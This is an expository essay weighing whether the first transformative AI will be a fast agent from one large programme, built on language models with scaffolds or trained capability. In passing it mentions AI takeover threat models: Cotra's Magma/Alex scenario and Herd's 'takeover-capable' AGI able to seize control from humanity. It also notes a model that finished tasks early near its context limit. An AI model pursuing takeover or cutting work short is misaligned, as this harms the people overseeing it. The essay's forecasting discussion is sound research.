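# Whether the first transformative AI will be a fast agent from one large development programme

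## The claim and its five parts

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No system has done that yet, and people who forecast AI disagree about what the first one will be. Many of them expect an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out its own actions. They expect one very large development programme to build it within a few years, using a language model of the kind that companies already sell. Their opponents accept only some of this. Some think a different kind of AI will transform the world first. Others think that many ordinary tools and services will remake the economy before any single agent can.

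The form and date of the first system matter to anyone who has to prepare for it. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why to Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). If the date is near, planners probably know which institutions will build the system and roughly how it will work, so they can fund specific research. If it is many decades off, the people who will build it may still be children, and slow, broad measures such as education look better.

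### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions of the term for Open Philanthropy. The rough one is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. The detailed one offers three conditions, any of which is enough:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
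- AI systems could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition.

Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other and that both leave a good deal to judgement.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative" means. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that people confused the term with the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

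Cotra uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, at about 30% a year instead of about 3%, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She based the factor of ten on the industrial revolution. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she put growth at roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and 1% after it.

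She also left the form of the software open in her definition. It could be one program or something more like a distributed industrial revolution. She needed something concrete for her calculations, so she estimated the computation needed to train a single model that would produce the speed-up if people copied it and used it everywhere. She told Filan that a set of specialised models might get there sooner. The definition therefore cannot settle the dispute about agents, since either one agent or ten thousand separate products could meet it.

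Transformative AI is defined by its effect, whereas two related terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, are defined by ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for a system that goes well beyond human performance in virtually every domain. AI could transform the world without being either. Karnofsky imagined systems that speed up technology enormously by reading the scientific literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, but lack many other human abilities. Conversely, an AGI that cost too much to run outside a laboratory would have very little effect on the world.

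The meaning of AGI has also become disputed. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the commentator Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 more or less qualified. Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, partly because the model could not run a vending machine at a profit. But she thought the argument hardly worth having. She proposed a more clear-cut milestone, an AI population that could keep reproducing itself indefinitely, including its chips and power stations, even if every human died.

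"Transformative" can be defined more or less strictly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted the term because AI might have very large effects without human-level abilities. They set the bar at practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life and society, which is lower than tenfold growth. The choice of bar affects whether the claim holds, because a range of useful products could more easily meet a lower bar before any impressive agent appears. The claim about a first agent makes most sense with the high bar of Karnofsky and Cotra.

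"First" is also ambiguous. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, distinguishes the date when someone develops transformative AI from the date when society changes, and notes that forecasts mostly concern the development date. For tools and services, the gap between the two dates is the time that firms and individuals take to adopt them. The group argues that adoption may be the wrong way to think about a powerful agent, because the pace of change would depend on what the agent is able and inclined to do.

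### From a foundation model to an agent

These agents start from a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Its examples included GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that did many tasks passably without being explicitly trained to do them.

Such a model is a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, developers feed the network a huge amount of text, and often images and audio, and it learns to predict that data. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm shifts the weights a little. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds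 of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of information about the world but has not been trained to carry out users' requests.

Post-training is all later training that changes the weights. Some of it shows the model good examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards whatever scored well. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is correct or a program passes its tests. Automatic checks suit agents particularly well because they can reward finishing a long job as well as giving a good single answer. Bengio and colleagues found that earlier improvements had come largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but that since January 2025 they had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at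 the time of use.

Even after post-training, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a loop to act in. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop that can observe an environment, plan, call tools, update memory and check the outcome. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes the same loop as the core of every AI agent.

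ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a programmer who asks the agent to fix a bug in the part of a program that handles log-ins. In a typical loop, the work would go like this:

1. The scaffold combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model as a prompt.
2. The model's output names an action, such as reading a certain file. The scaffold, which is ordinary software, opens the file and adds its contents to the next prompt as an observation.
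3. The model's next output calls for the existing tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the error messages.
4. The model's output now contains an edit. The scaffold writes it to the file and runs the tests again, and perhaps an automatic style check turns up a small fault, which takes another round.
5. When the tests pass, the model produces a final answer in place of another action, and the loop stops.

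The weights stay the same throughout. Everything the agent has found out about the bug is stored in the growing prompt and in any notes the scaffold keeps.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, gives a compact notation for this. An agent at time t is a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold has four components: prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as scheduling or safety limits. The agent's behaviour depends on θ and Σ jointly. Better training improves θ and better engineering improves Σ, and either can turn a failing agent into a working one. The notation does not specify which has contributed more, and much of the disagreement about the first transformative AI is about that question.

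### Five statements in one

The prediction of a fast agent from one large programme bundles together five statements, any of which could be false while the others hold:

1. The first transformative system is an agent.
2. Its developers build it on existing foundation models.
3. A large programme builds it, and not a small team.
4. One programme is clearly ahead of the others.
5. It arrives fast.

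The claim that the system is an agent would be false if specialised products, each doing one job on request, together produced tenfold growth. The claim about foundation models concerns the kind of model, not a particular set of weights. A successor that developers pretrain on broad data and then post-train would count, however much larger it was. A system that learned mainly in some other way would not, although people would dispute whether a hybrid with a language model as one component counted.

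It can be unclear whether an agent came from a large programme, because different organisations may build its model and its scaffold. A programme here means one organisation's effort to build frontier AI, including its staff, computing power and unreleased models. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is too much for a small team. But a small team could build the scaffold, since companies already build products on models they rent from others. If ten people wrote the software that turned a rented model into a transformative agent, they and the large programme would both have some claim to it, and a fair split of the credit would depend on how much each contributed to the agent's performance.

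A large programme does not necessarily have a clear lead. Several programmes could each spend billions and reach the same point within weeks of one another. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether one was ahead, since the public knows little about the systems companies use only internally.

"Fast" has two meanings, which people mix up. An agent can be quick to develop, so that only a few years separate today's systems from a transformative one. Researchers track this partly by the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent can also be quick to run. If it works at ten times the speed of a person, it does a year's work in about five weeks, and its owner can run many copies at once. Neither kind of speed guarantees the other. A very fast worker might take thirty years to invent, and an agent that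 arrived next year might be slow and expensive, because models that reason at length use more computation on every task. The fifth statement is about speed of development. Running speed matters more for what happens afterwards, and for whether a programme that uses its own agents for research can turn a small lead into a large one.

### Why the odds do not simply multiply

Suppose, for illustration, that the five statements are independent and that each has an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so someone who gives each statement those odds should think the whole claim is probably false. At 90% each, the chance that all five are true is 59%, and at 70% each it is 17%.

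But the parts are not independent, so their individual odds only loosely limit the chance that all five are true. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five could be as high as 80%, if they are always true or false together, or as low as zero, if exactly one is always false. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of the first part by the probability of each later part given that the earlier ones are true.

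An early date would make other parts of the claim more likely. If transformative AI comes within a few years, researchers will have had little time to invent a replacement for the foundation model, and the organisations that already own the chips and employ the staff are the most likely to build it. Suppose the chance of an early date is 80%, as before, and each of the other four statements has a 90% chance if the date is early and a 40% chance if it is late. Each of the four still has an 80% chance overall. But if we make the simplifying assumption that they are independent of one another once the date is fixed, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 52%. This makes the whole claim slightly more likely than not, when before it was less likely than not.

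Cotra noticed the same link in a scenario close to the full claim. Her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a single general-purpose "scientist model" called Alex in the near future. Copies of Alex then produce decades' worth of innovation in months. Cotra did not think this was the most likely course. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between different models, and years of continuous training in real use. But she thought that the sooner transformative AI arrives, the more likely it is to arrive in roughly this way, and she saw more than a 5% chance that it would arrive within ten years. She made Magma the only company in the story as a simplification, so the essay does not support the idea of a clear leader.

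But some parts of the claim make others less likely, so a forecaster who raises the odds on one part may have to lower them on another. If existing foundation models are enough, then every large programme already knows most of what it needs to build transformative AI, and a clear lead becomes harder to keep. A secret breakthrough in some new kind of AI could give one programme a long lead, but it would make the part about foundation models false.

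Some people expect the first transformative AI to be an agent built around a language model. They think today's models already have most of the intelligence needed, and that memory, tools and a good loop can turn it into sustained work. Others also expect an agent, but think its ability will come from training the model's weights and that the scaffold around the model will be thin and replaceable. Critics of language models expect a different kind of AI to overtake these models before they transform anything. The case for tools and services instead of an agent starts from the suggestion in Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) that much of the world may already have changed by the time AI's most dramatic challenges arrive.

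## The case for an agent built around a language model

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Seth Herd argued that language models already had much of what a general intelligence needs and that programmers could add the rest from outside. He had spent about twenty years building neural network models of how the human brain plans, remembers and decides. He compared a language model to a person with excellent language but no goals, very little ability to direct their own thinking, and no memory of anything that had happened to them. He called a model with these missing parts added a "language model cognitive architecture", in practice an agent with a fairly elaborate scaffold. By September 2024 he was describing such agents as likely candidates for the first AGIs that can improve themselves, on a reference page titled *Language model cognitive architecture* on the online forum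 LessWrong.

### Adding the missing parts

Executive function is psychologists' term for the ability to direct one's own thinking, which includes choosing a goal, checking progress and noticing that an approach has stopped working. When people use a chatbot, they supply all of this themselves, because they know what they want, write a prompt, judge the answer and decide whether to try again. Herd pointed out that a fairly simple scaffold could take over those jobs.

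AutoGPT, an open-source program popular that spring, already did so. It prompted the model to divide the user's goal into subgoals and to judge after each action whether it had worked. But it often got stuck in loops or wandered off the task. Herd compared the wandering to the behaviour of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, and he thought the remedies were obvious. The program could occasionally prompt the model to check whether its recent steps looked repetitive, and could keep putting the main goal back into the prompt.

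Episodic memory is memory for particular experiences rather than general facts. A scaffold can imitate it by saving a text record of each step and converting each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Records about similar things get similar numbers, so in a new situation the scaffold finds the closest records and pastes them into the prompt. Herd likened this to human recall, in which a partial match with the present brings back a whole past experience.

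He expected these parts to strengthen one another. Suppose an agent tries to order a hairbrush and fails. If the scaffold searches its memory for similar episodes, it may retrieve every shopping trip on record. If it first prompts the model to identify the step that went wrong, it can search for that step alone. The search would then return earlier orders from similar websites if the problem was the order form, or cases where a shop listed the product under another name if the agent couldn't find it. Memory also helps executive function, because an agent with a record of which tools and strategies failed last time can avoid them.

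An addition outside the language model might make an agent much more reliable without any change to the model. If a job has 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the job, the agent finishes about 8% of such jobs (0.95⁵⁰). With a check that catches four errors in five, never rejects good work and allows one retry, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time and the agent finishes about 55% of the jobs. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit Herd's later point that people manage long tasks by frequently checking and correcting their work, and do not need to be nearly perfect at each step. The plan could fail if the model is poor at recognising its own errors. If it recognises only one in five, the same check raises the success rate from 8% to just 13%.

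Herd concluded that progress towards AGI could be faster than anyone would expect from the growth of the models alone. Work on scaffolds needs little computing power, so individuals and small companies could contribute, and each improvement would make the others more useful. He cautioned that calls to the best models are slow and expensive and that continued work on large models might overtake the approach, and he declined to give dates.

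This argument makes it more likely that the first transformative AI will be an agent, that it will use an existing kind of model, and that it will arrive early. But it makes a clear lead for one large programme less likely, because the missing parts would be cheap to build and the ideas behind them would be public. Herd expected many competing AGIs.

### Herd's later view, and Nesov's reply

Herd (2025), in *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, put the chance that AGI would come by this route at perhaps 60%. "Takeover-capable" means able to seize control from humanity against its will, and an agent might well transform the economy before it could do that. Herd defined language-model agents broadly, as any system that relies on a model substantially trained on human language, with a lot of scaffolding or a little, so a heavily trained model in a bare loop would count.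 His 60% is therefore an estimate that AGI will be based on language models, and it doesn't specify how much of the ability will come from the scaffold.

Caleb Biddulph pointed out in reply to Herd that it is hard to think of an agent that would not qualify under that definition. He considered two systems from Google DeepMind. SIMA learned mainly from video but still had to be trained to follow instructions in ordinary language. AlphaProof works entirely in formal mathematics, yet its developers started from a language model. Herd answered that he had in mind some new approach that does not really depend on a body of text, or AI that does not use neural networks.

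In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov suggested that agency alone might be enough to sustain a cycle of self-improvement, even if the AI could not come up with important new ideas. By agency he meant skilled use of tools, with high reliability when an action is costly. Like a competent engineer, the AI would apply established methods to build its next version, and in time one of those versions might acquire the abilities that the first one lacked. If that is right, the first agent does not have to be a complete general intelligence, and it could arrive much sooner.

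Nesov immediately added that an AI without good ideas might waste so much effort that its speed gave it no advantage. In that case, research led by people would still be faster, and the supply of computing power would mostly set the pace. Herd thought this was a somewhat separate question. He thought general problem-solving is so useful that developers will inevitably build it, so a long period with reliable but unoriginal agents is unlikely. Nesov's cycle depends on how much of AI research is routine engineering, and neither of them gave a measurement of that.

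A month later Herd still thought that agents built on language models were "the single likeliest route to AGI", but he also admitted that developing them was proving harder than he had first feared. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) he listed three kinds of memory that developers could already give an agent:

- They can manage the contents of the prompt, for example by summarising the state of the task.
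- They can store records outside the model and retrieve them when they become relevant.
- They can train the model further on what it has learned.

The last of these changes the weights, so it is not strictly an addition from outside. Herd found that agents were not yet competent enough to decide what to remember, so their developers decided for them, task by task.

More recent research partly supports his diagnosis but gives less support to his view of how easily the problem can be fixed. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that foundation models remain badly limited in accumulating experience, and that the answer is to combine learning in the weights with learning from the prompt. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests whether agents improve with experience. Its tasks come from six fields, including software engineering and forecasting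 disease outbreaks, and the tasks in each field share some hidden regularity that an agent with memory could discover, such as the layout of a body of code or the habits of an opponent. The agents tested, which ranged from plain models with a growing prompt to ones with dedicated memory systems, left clear room for improvement and often drew too much from whatever they had just observed. This suggests that attaching a store of records will not be enough, because an agent also has to work out which lessons will still hold next time.

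Language models have acquired some of their executive function through training, a route that Herd did not emphasise in 2023. Models that reason at length often produce the word "wait" before they go back over a step. They picked up this habit in training, so developers did not have to build it into a scaffold. The discussion of his essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026) compares the habit to a mechanism in the brain that halts an action to allow more thought. Herd still thought in February 2026 that language models lacked skills that help people to catch their own mistakes, and the 50-step calculation depends on those skills.

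### Two ways beyond imitation

Owen Cotton-Barratt reached a similar forecast in 2023 by considering what a language model imitates. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write. A real model therefore approximates the best model that anyone could train on all existing text, which itself approximates a perfect predictor of human writing. As models get closer to these ideals, they should write more like the most capable and best-informed people. But nothing in pretraining obviously pushes them far past that level, so he thought it was a mistake to assume that the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would continue in a straight line to superhuman ability.

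One reader objected that a perfect predictor of text would be superintelligent, partly because the training data include things no person could work out unaided, such as the output of statistical programs. Cotton-Barratt replied that he did not deny that models could do superhuman things. He expected the trend to change somewhere near human ability, because the source of improvement would run out and developers would need other, probably slower, methods. This is easier to defend than the claim that models cannot exceed human ability.

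He saw two such methods, and expected developers to combine them. The first is finetuning, or post-training aimed at success in particular tasks. It works best where success is easy to measure. Developers can generate as many chess games as they need and train a model to choose better moves than the best human players choose by intuition. Collecting enough examples for a task like building a profitable company looks much harder.

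The second is scaffolding that gives the model time to reflect. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, so it cannot do a long calculation in one step. Cotton-Barratt's example was finding the remainder when dividing a 352-digit number by a 219-digit one, which even a very strong model would almost certainly get wrong if it had to answer at once. A scaffold can divide such a problem into pieces and call the model separately for each. People's considered answers are often better than their snap judgements. If the same holds for a model whose snap judgements are about as good as a person's, its considered answers could be better than most people's.

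Models already did better with more thinking time in 2023. Cotton-Barratt thought runaway progress would require this improvement to continue more or less without limit as thinking time grew, as it arguably does for humanity as a whole. Developers could then train a new model on the answers the old one reached after long thinking, and repeat the process. He guessed that each round might cost between $100 million and $100 billion, and that repeated rounds could still bring centuries' worth of progress in how to think within a year. He expected the returns from scaffolds that improve scaffolds to be too small for runaway progress, but called this guesswork.

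Cotton-Barratt's account partly supports both sides of the dispute. He also thought that cheap expert advice, software and automated management might together change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, before AI could fully take over research or the work of making and carrying out plans. In that case, AI services would transform the world first, and the agent would come later.

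Both men also had a reason to hope that scaffolds would matter. A scaffolded agent does much of its planning in ordinary language, which people can read and check, so it looks easier to keep safe than a model whose goals come from training. Herd has admitted that he cannot tell whether some of his ideas about building such agents safely are wishful thinking. This hope is a reason to look for evidence from people who do not share it, though it does not make the forecast wrong.

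### "Unhobbling"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea its best-known name, "unhobbling", in June 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that models had abilities they could not use because they were "hobbled" in simple ways. Until shortly before, for instance, a model had to answer a mathematics problem at once. Prompting it to write out its steps, a technique known as chain of thought, helped on such problems as much as increasing effective compute more than tenfold. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

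Aschenbrenner thought that three further changes would turn a chatbot into something like a colleague. The model needed the background that a new employee picks up in the first month, perhaps from a very long prompt. It also needed to use a computer as a person does, and to think for much longer. Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or about 240,000 in a forty-hour week. He estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought.

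Aschenbrenner estimated the value of longer thinking using a result from the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play made up for ten times less in training. He calculated that if language models followed the same rule, a ten-thousandfold increase in thinking would be worth roughly a thousandfold increase in training, or about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Whether they do is very uncertain, because Hex, unlike most work, has fixed rules and a clear winner.

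Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027. He argued that such an agent might transform the economy before simpler tools did, even if the tools came first. Firms take years to rearrange their work around a tool, but they could take on an agent much as they take on a new employee. The agent might therefore arrive before firms had made good use of the tools.

"Unhobbling" includes training as well as scaffolding, and readers who equate it with scaffolding will overestimate what can be added from outside the model. Aschenbrenner's list begins with reinforcement learning from human ratings, which changes the weights. He also cites a set of agent tasks on which the evaluation group METR saw success rise from 5% to nearly 40% with the same GPT-4 base model, through a mix of better post-training, tools and scaffolds. He expected that a small amount of reinforcement learning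 might teach models to plan and correct themselves. Chain of thought did move from prompting into training. Researchers described it as a prompting technique in 2022, and about two years later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length. This history bears out the idea that models had unused abilities, and a good deal of the credit for releasing them belongs to training.

### Why human-level ability could be enough

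An agent no cleverer than a capable person could still be transformative, because its owner could copy it and run it fast. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) argues that if AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could grow as fast as the number of AI chips, which can double in a year, unlike the human population. The economy could then grow many times faster than it does now. The paper estimated that OpenAI already had the computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could do at the time.

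Aschenbrenner applied the same reasoning to research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the next chapter of his series, he imagined replacing the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory with the AI equivalent of perhaps 100 million people, soon working at ten or more times human speed.

The figures here are illustrative, except for the starting point of 20 million digital workers, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's "tens of millions". If those workers became good enough to do AI research and the company assigned 1% of them to it, it would have 200,000 extra researchers, 500 times as many as a human staff of 400. Alternatively, it could use roughly the same chips to run 20,000 copies at ten times human speed.

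Progress would not be 500 times faster, however, because research also involves waiting for experiments. Suppose a project takes a human team ten months, with eight spent thinking and programming and two spent waiting for experiments. If agents think and program ten times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the project takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 months, which is about 3.6 times faster. Extra copies could shorten the 0.8 months and run more projects side by side, but this project would still take at least two months. Copies also share the agent's faults, so if it is bad at choosing which experiments to run, 200,000 copies of it will be too. This is Nesov's worry on a larger scale.

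The number of copies of an agent that a company can afford to run is rising quickly. A September 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year in November 2026, and OpenAI's threefold. If both trends held and Anthropic spent a constant share of its computing budget on running an agent of fixed ability, it could run about fifty times as many copies after one year. However, the price trend comes from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and prices for long and messy jobs may not fall as fast. Even so, a company could soon go from running one expensive human-level agent to running a very large number of them, which is the best reason to think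 that the first such agent would matter so much.

### What should happen if this view is right

If the main obstacle is missing parts, then better scaffolds should produce large gains without any change to the model's weights. Researchers can test this by changing the scaffold while holding the model fixed, and then doing the reverse. It would count against Herd if new models in a bare loop regularly beat older ones in elaborate scaffolds, or if a given scaffold helped each new model less than the one before. Such measurements exist, and they are more direct evidence on this dispute than any analogy with the brain.

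Small teams should also be able to do important work with rented models. AutoGPT accomplished little of practical use, but one early program is a poor test. Useful products from small companies are weak evidence too, since almost everyone in the dispute expects them. Stronger evidence would be a small team's agent that outperformed the model owner's own agent on long, difficult jobs and stayed ahead for more than a few months. If owners always caught up quickly by training the same skills into the weights, small teams would in effect be doing product research for the owners.

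Lastly, on this view, agents should become reliable at long tasks while they are still poor at other things, such as having original ideas, because Nesov's cycle of self-improvement needs agents of that kind. The evidence from 2026 is awkward for this prediction. In a July recording, Wiblin (2026) described models that still struggled with complex real-world tasks. He reviewed experiments that try to measure the problem, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counted the gap between models' performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. If that gap closes as developers improve memory and error-checking, Herd's diagnosis will look right. If models keep getting better at hard, self-contained problems but still cannot run a shop, they will have become brilliant before they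 became dependable agents, contrary to this prediction.

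## The case that capability comes from training

Herd designed his agent by asking which parts of the human mind a language model lacks. Four years earlier, the computer scientist Rich Sutton had warned against this approach in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that building in "how we think we think" helps at first but fails in the long run. People who apply his lesson to agents expect the first transformative system's abilities to come from its weights, and its scaffold to be thin and easy to replace.

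### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's first example was chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning then did better still, with less human knowledge and more computation.

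He attributed the pattern to the length of research projects. Researchers tend to treat the available computing power as fixed, so they improve a system by adding knowledge by hand. Over a period slightly longer than a project, computing power becomes far cheaper. Search and learning can use the extra power, but hand-written knowledge doesn't improve with it and can make the system too complicated to benefit from general methods.

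A scaffold like Herd's consists largely of hand-written knowledge about how to work, such as when to set subgoals and when to check for repetition. In an interview, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described a constant choice between engineering that might extend the model's ability by 10–20% in some field and waiting for the next model. *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, a set of notes on the interview, reports that his team keeps a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. In a transcript of the interview, Cherny also says that no part of Claude Code had been around six months earlier.

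But Sutton's lesson counts mainly against scaffolds that contain an engineer's advice. He named search alongside learning as a method that keeps improving with more computation, and a scaffold that runs a model on a problem a thousand times and keeps the best answer is doing a kind of search. The lesson also generalises from a few fields in which success is easy to measure, and even there researchers kept some hand-built structure. Sutton noted that modern vision systems still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. Even if the lesson is right, present training methods may not be good enough, and Sutton himself doubts that language models learn in the right way.

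### AutoGPT's short career

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. It became the top trending project on GitHub, where programmers share code, and the company had raised $12 million by October, but AutoGPT's results did not justify the excitement.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AI assistants on questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. People took about 6 to 17 minutes per question and got 92% right. GPT-4 got about 15% right when a person chose suitable tools for it, such as a web browser.

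*MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports scores for AutoGPT on the 300 GAIA questions whose answers are secret. AutoGPT, running on GPT-4, answered 5% correctly and GPT-4 alone answered 4%, a difference of three questions that could be luck. AutoGPT did better than GPT-4 alone on the easiest questions and worse on the middle group, and neither answered any of the hardest. GPT-4 did far better when a person chose its tools than when AutoGPT managed the work, which suggests that AutoGPT's loop was poor at the job Herd wanted a scaffold to do.

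However, the same comparison includes FRIDAY, another agent built on GPT-4, which scored 24%. AutoGPT therefore failed partly because it was a bad scaffold, and its failure doesn't rule out that a better one could have got more out of GPT-4. By 2025, the best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored about 65% on a different set of 165 GAIA questions. Developers had improved both models and scaffolds by then, so the rise in scores doesn't show which mattered more. Supporters of the training view rely more on what happened to particular parts of the scaffold.

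### How models absorbed the scaffold's work

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI who worked on its first reasoning model, o1, gave the clearest account of this in June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Before reasoning models, developers put a lot of work into scaffolds, systems that called GPT-4o many times to produce something like reasoning. Then OpenAI trained models to reason, and developers could give them the same question without a scaffold. Brown said the old scaffolds often made the results worse. This is plausible, because a scaffold that divides up a problem for a model that plans poorly will force the same division on one that plans well.

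Brown called scaffolds a "crutch" and expected better models to replace even those built around reasoning models. When others began to test models on Pokémon with elaborate scaffolds, he wanted OpenAI to test o3 without one, even though it would do badly. He thought the right response to a bad score was to improve the model, which might then do better at everything. He still thought scaffolds were worth building for immediate gains, but advised developers not to spend six months on something that a new model might make useless.

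After training models to reason, OpenAI trained them to use tools. Bob McGrew, its former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the difference between o1-preview and o3 was that o3 could use tools in its chain of thought. This step was obvious but took months. OpenAI also used end-to-end training for Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. End-to-end training scores the result of a whole task done with real tools, so developers do not have to teach each step separately.

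Anthropic has published several examples from its own agents. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Engineers responded by clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that the behaviour was gone in the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, so the resets had become "dead weight".

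The document also bears on Herd's finding that developers still had to decide what their agents should store in memory. Anthropic gave successive models a folder for notes while they played Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town, and two of its 31 files said almost the same thing about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had won three of the game's badges and had ten organised files, which included lessons from its own mistakes. Both models could keep notes, but the newer one was much better at choosing what to write down.

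In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This was a much larger cut than the one made less than a year earlier, when a new version shortened the prompt from 188 lines to 169, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). Anthropic headed its explanation "Unhobbling Claude". Aschenbrenner had used "unhobbling" partly to mean giving models new tools, but Anthropic used it to mean removing instructions.

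Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that only the most advanced models get the short prompt, while older ones keep the full version. They also said that examples of good work, which had helped earlier models, now made the output less creative. This is good evidence that better models need less advice, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic deleted 80% of the scaffold, because the company moved some instructions, such as those on code review, into separate files that the model can open when it needs them, and gave Claude Code many more tools.

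Brown and the Anthropic engineers work for companies that sell models, so they have an interest in telling customers to wait for the next one. But Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and its engineers were describing parts of their own product that had stopped being useful.

### Why training can teach what a prompt cannot

Suppose a model tests its code before finishing in 10% of its attempts. Attempts with a test succeed 40% of the time, and attempts without one succeed 20% of the time. About 18% of the successful attempts will then include a test, so if developers train the model to imitate its successes, it will start testing its code about 18% of the time. Each round of this training doubles the odds of a test, and after five rounds the model tests its code 78% of the time, although nobody has told it to. These numbers are illustrative and real algorithms are more complicated, but they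 also reinforce whatever the model does more often when it succeeds.

A prompt could produce the same habit with one sentence, but describing when the habit is useful is much harder. Wu gave Willison an example from Claude Code, whose prompt used to tell the model always to verify changes to the part of a program that users see. This wasted time when someone only wanted to replace one phrase with another. The team reworded the instruction to apply only to larger changes, but Wu was still dissatisfied because it left open what counts as large.

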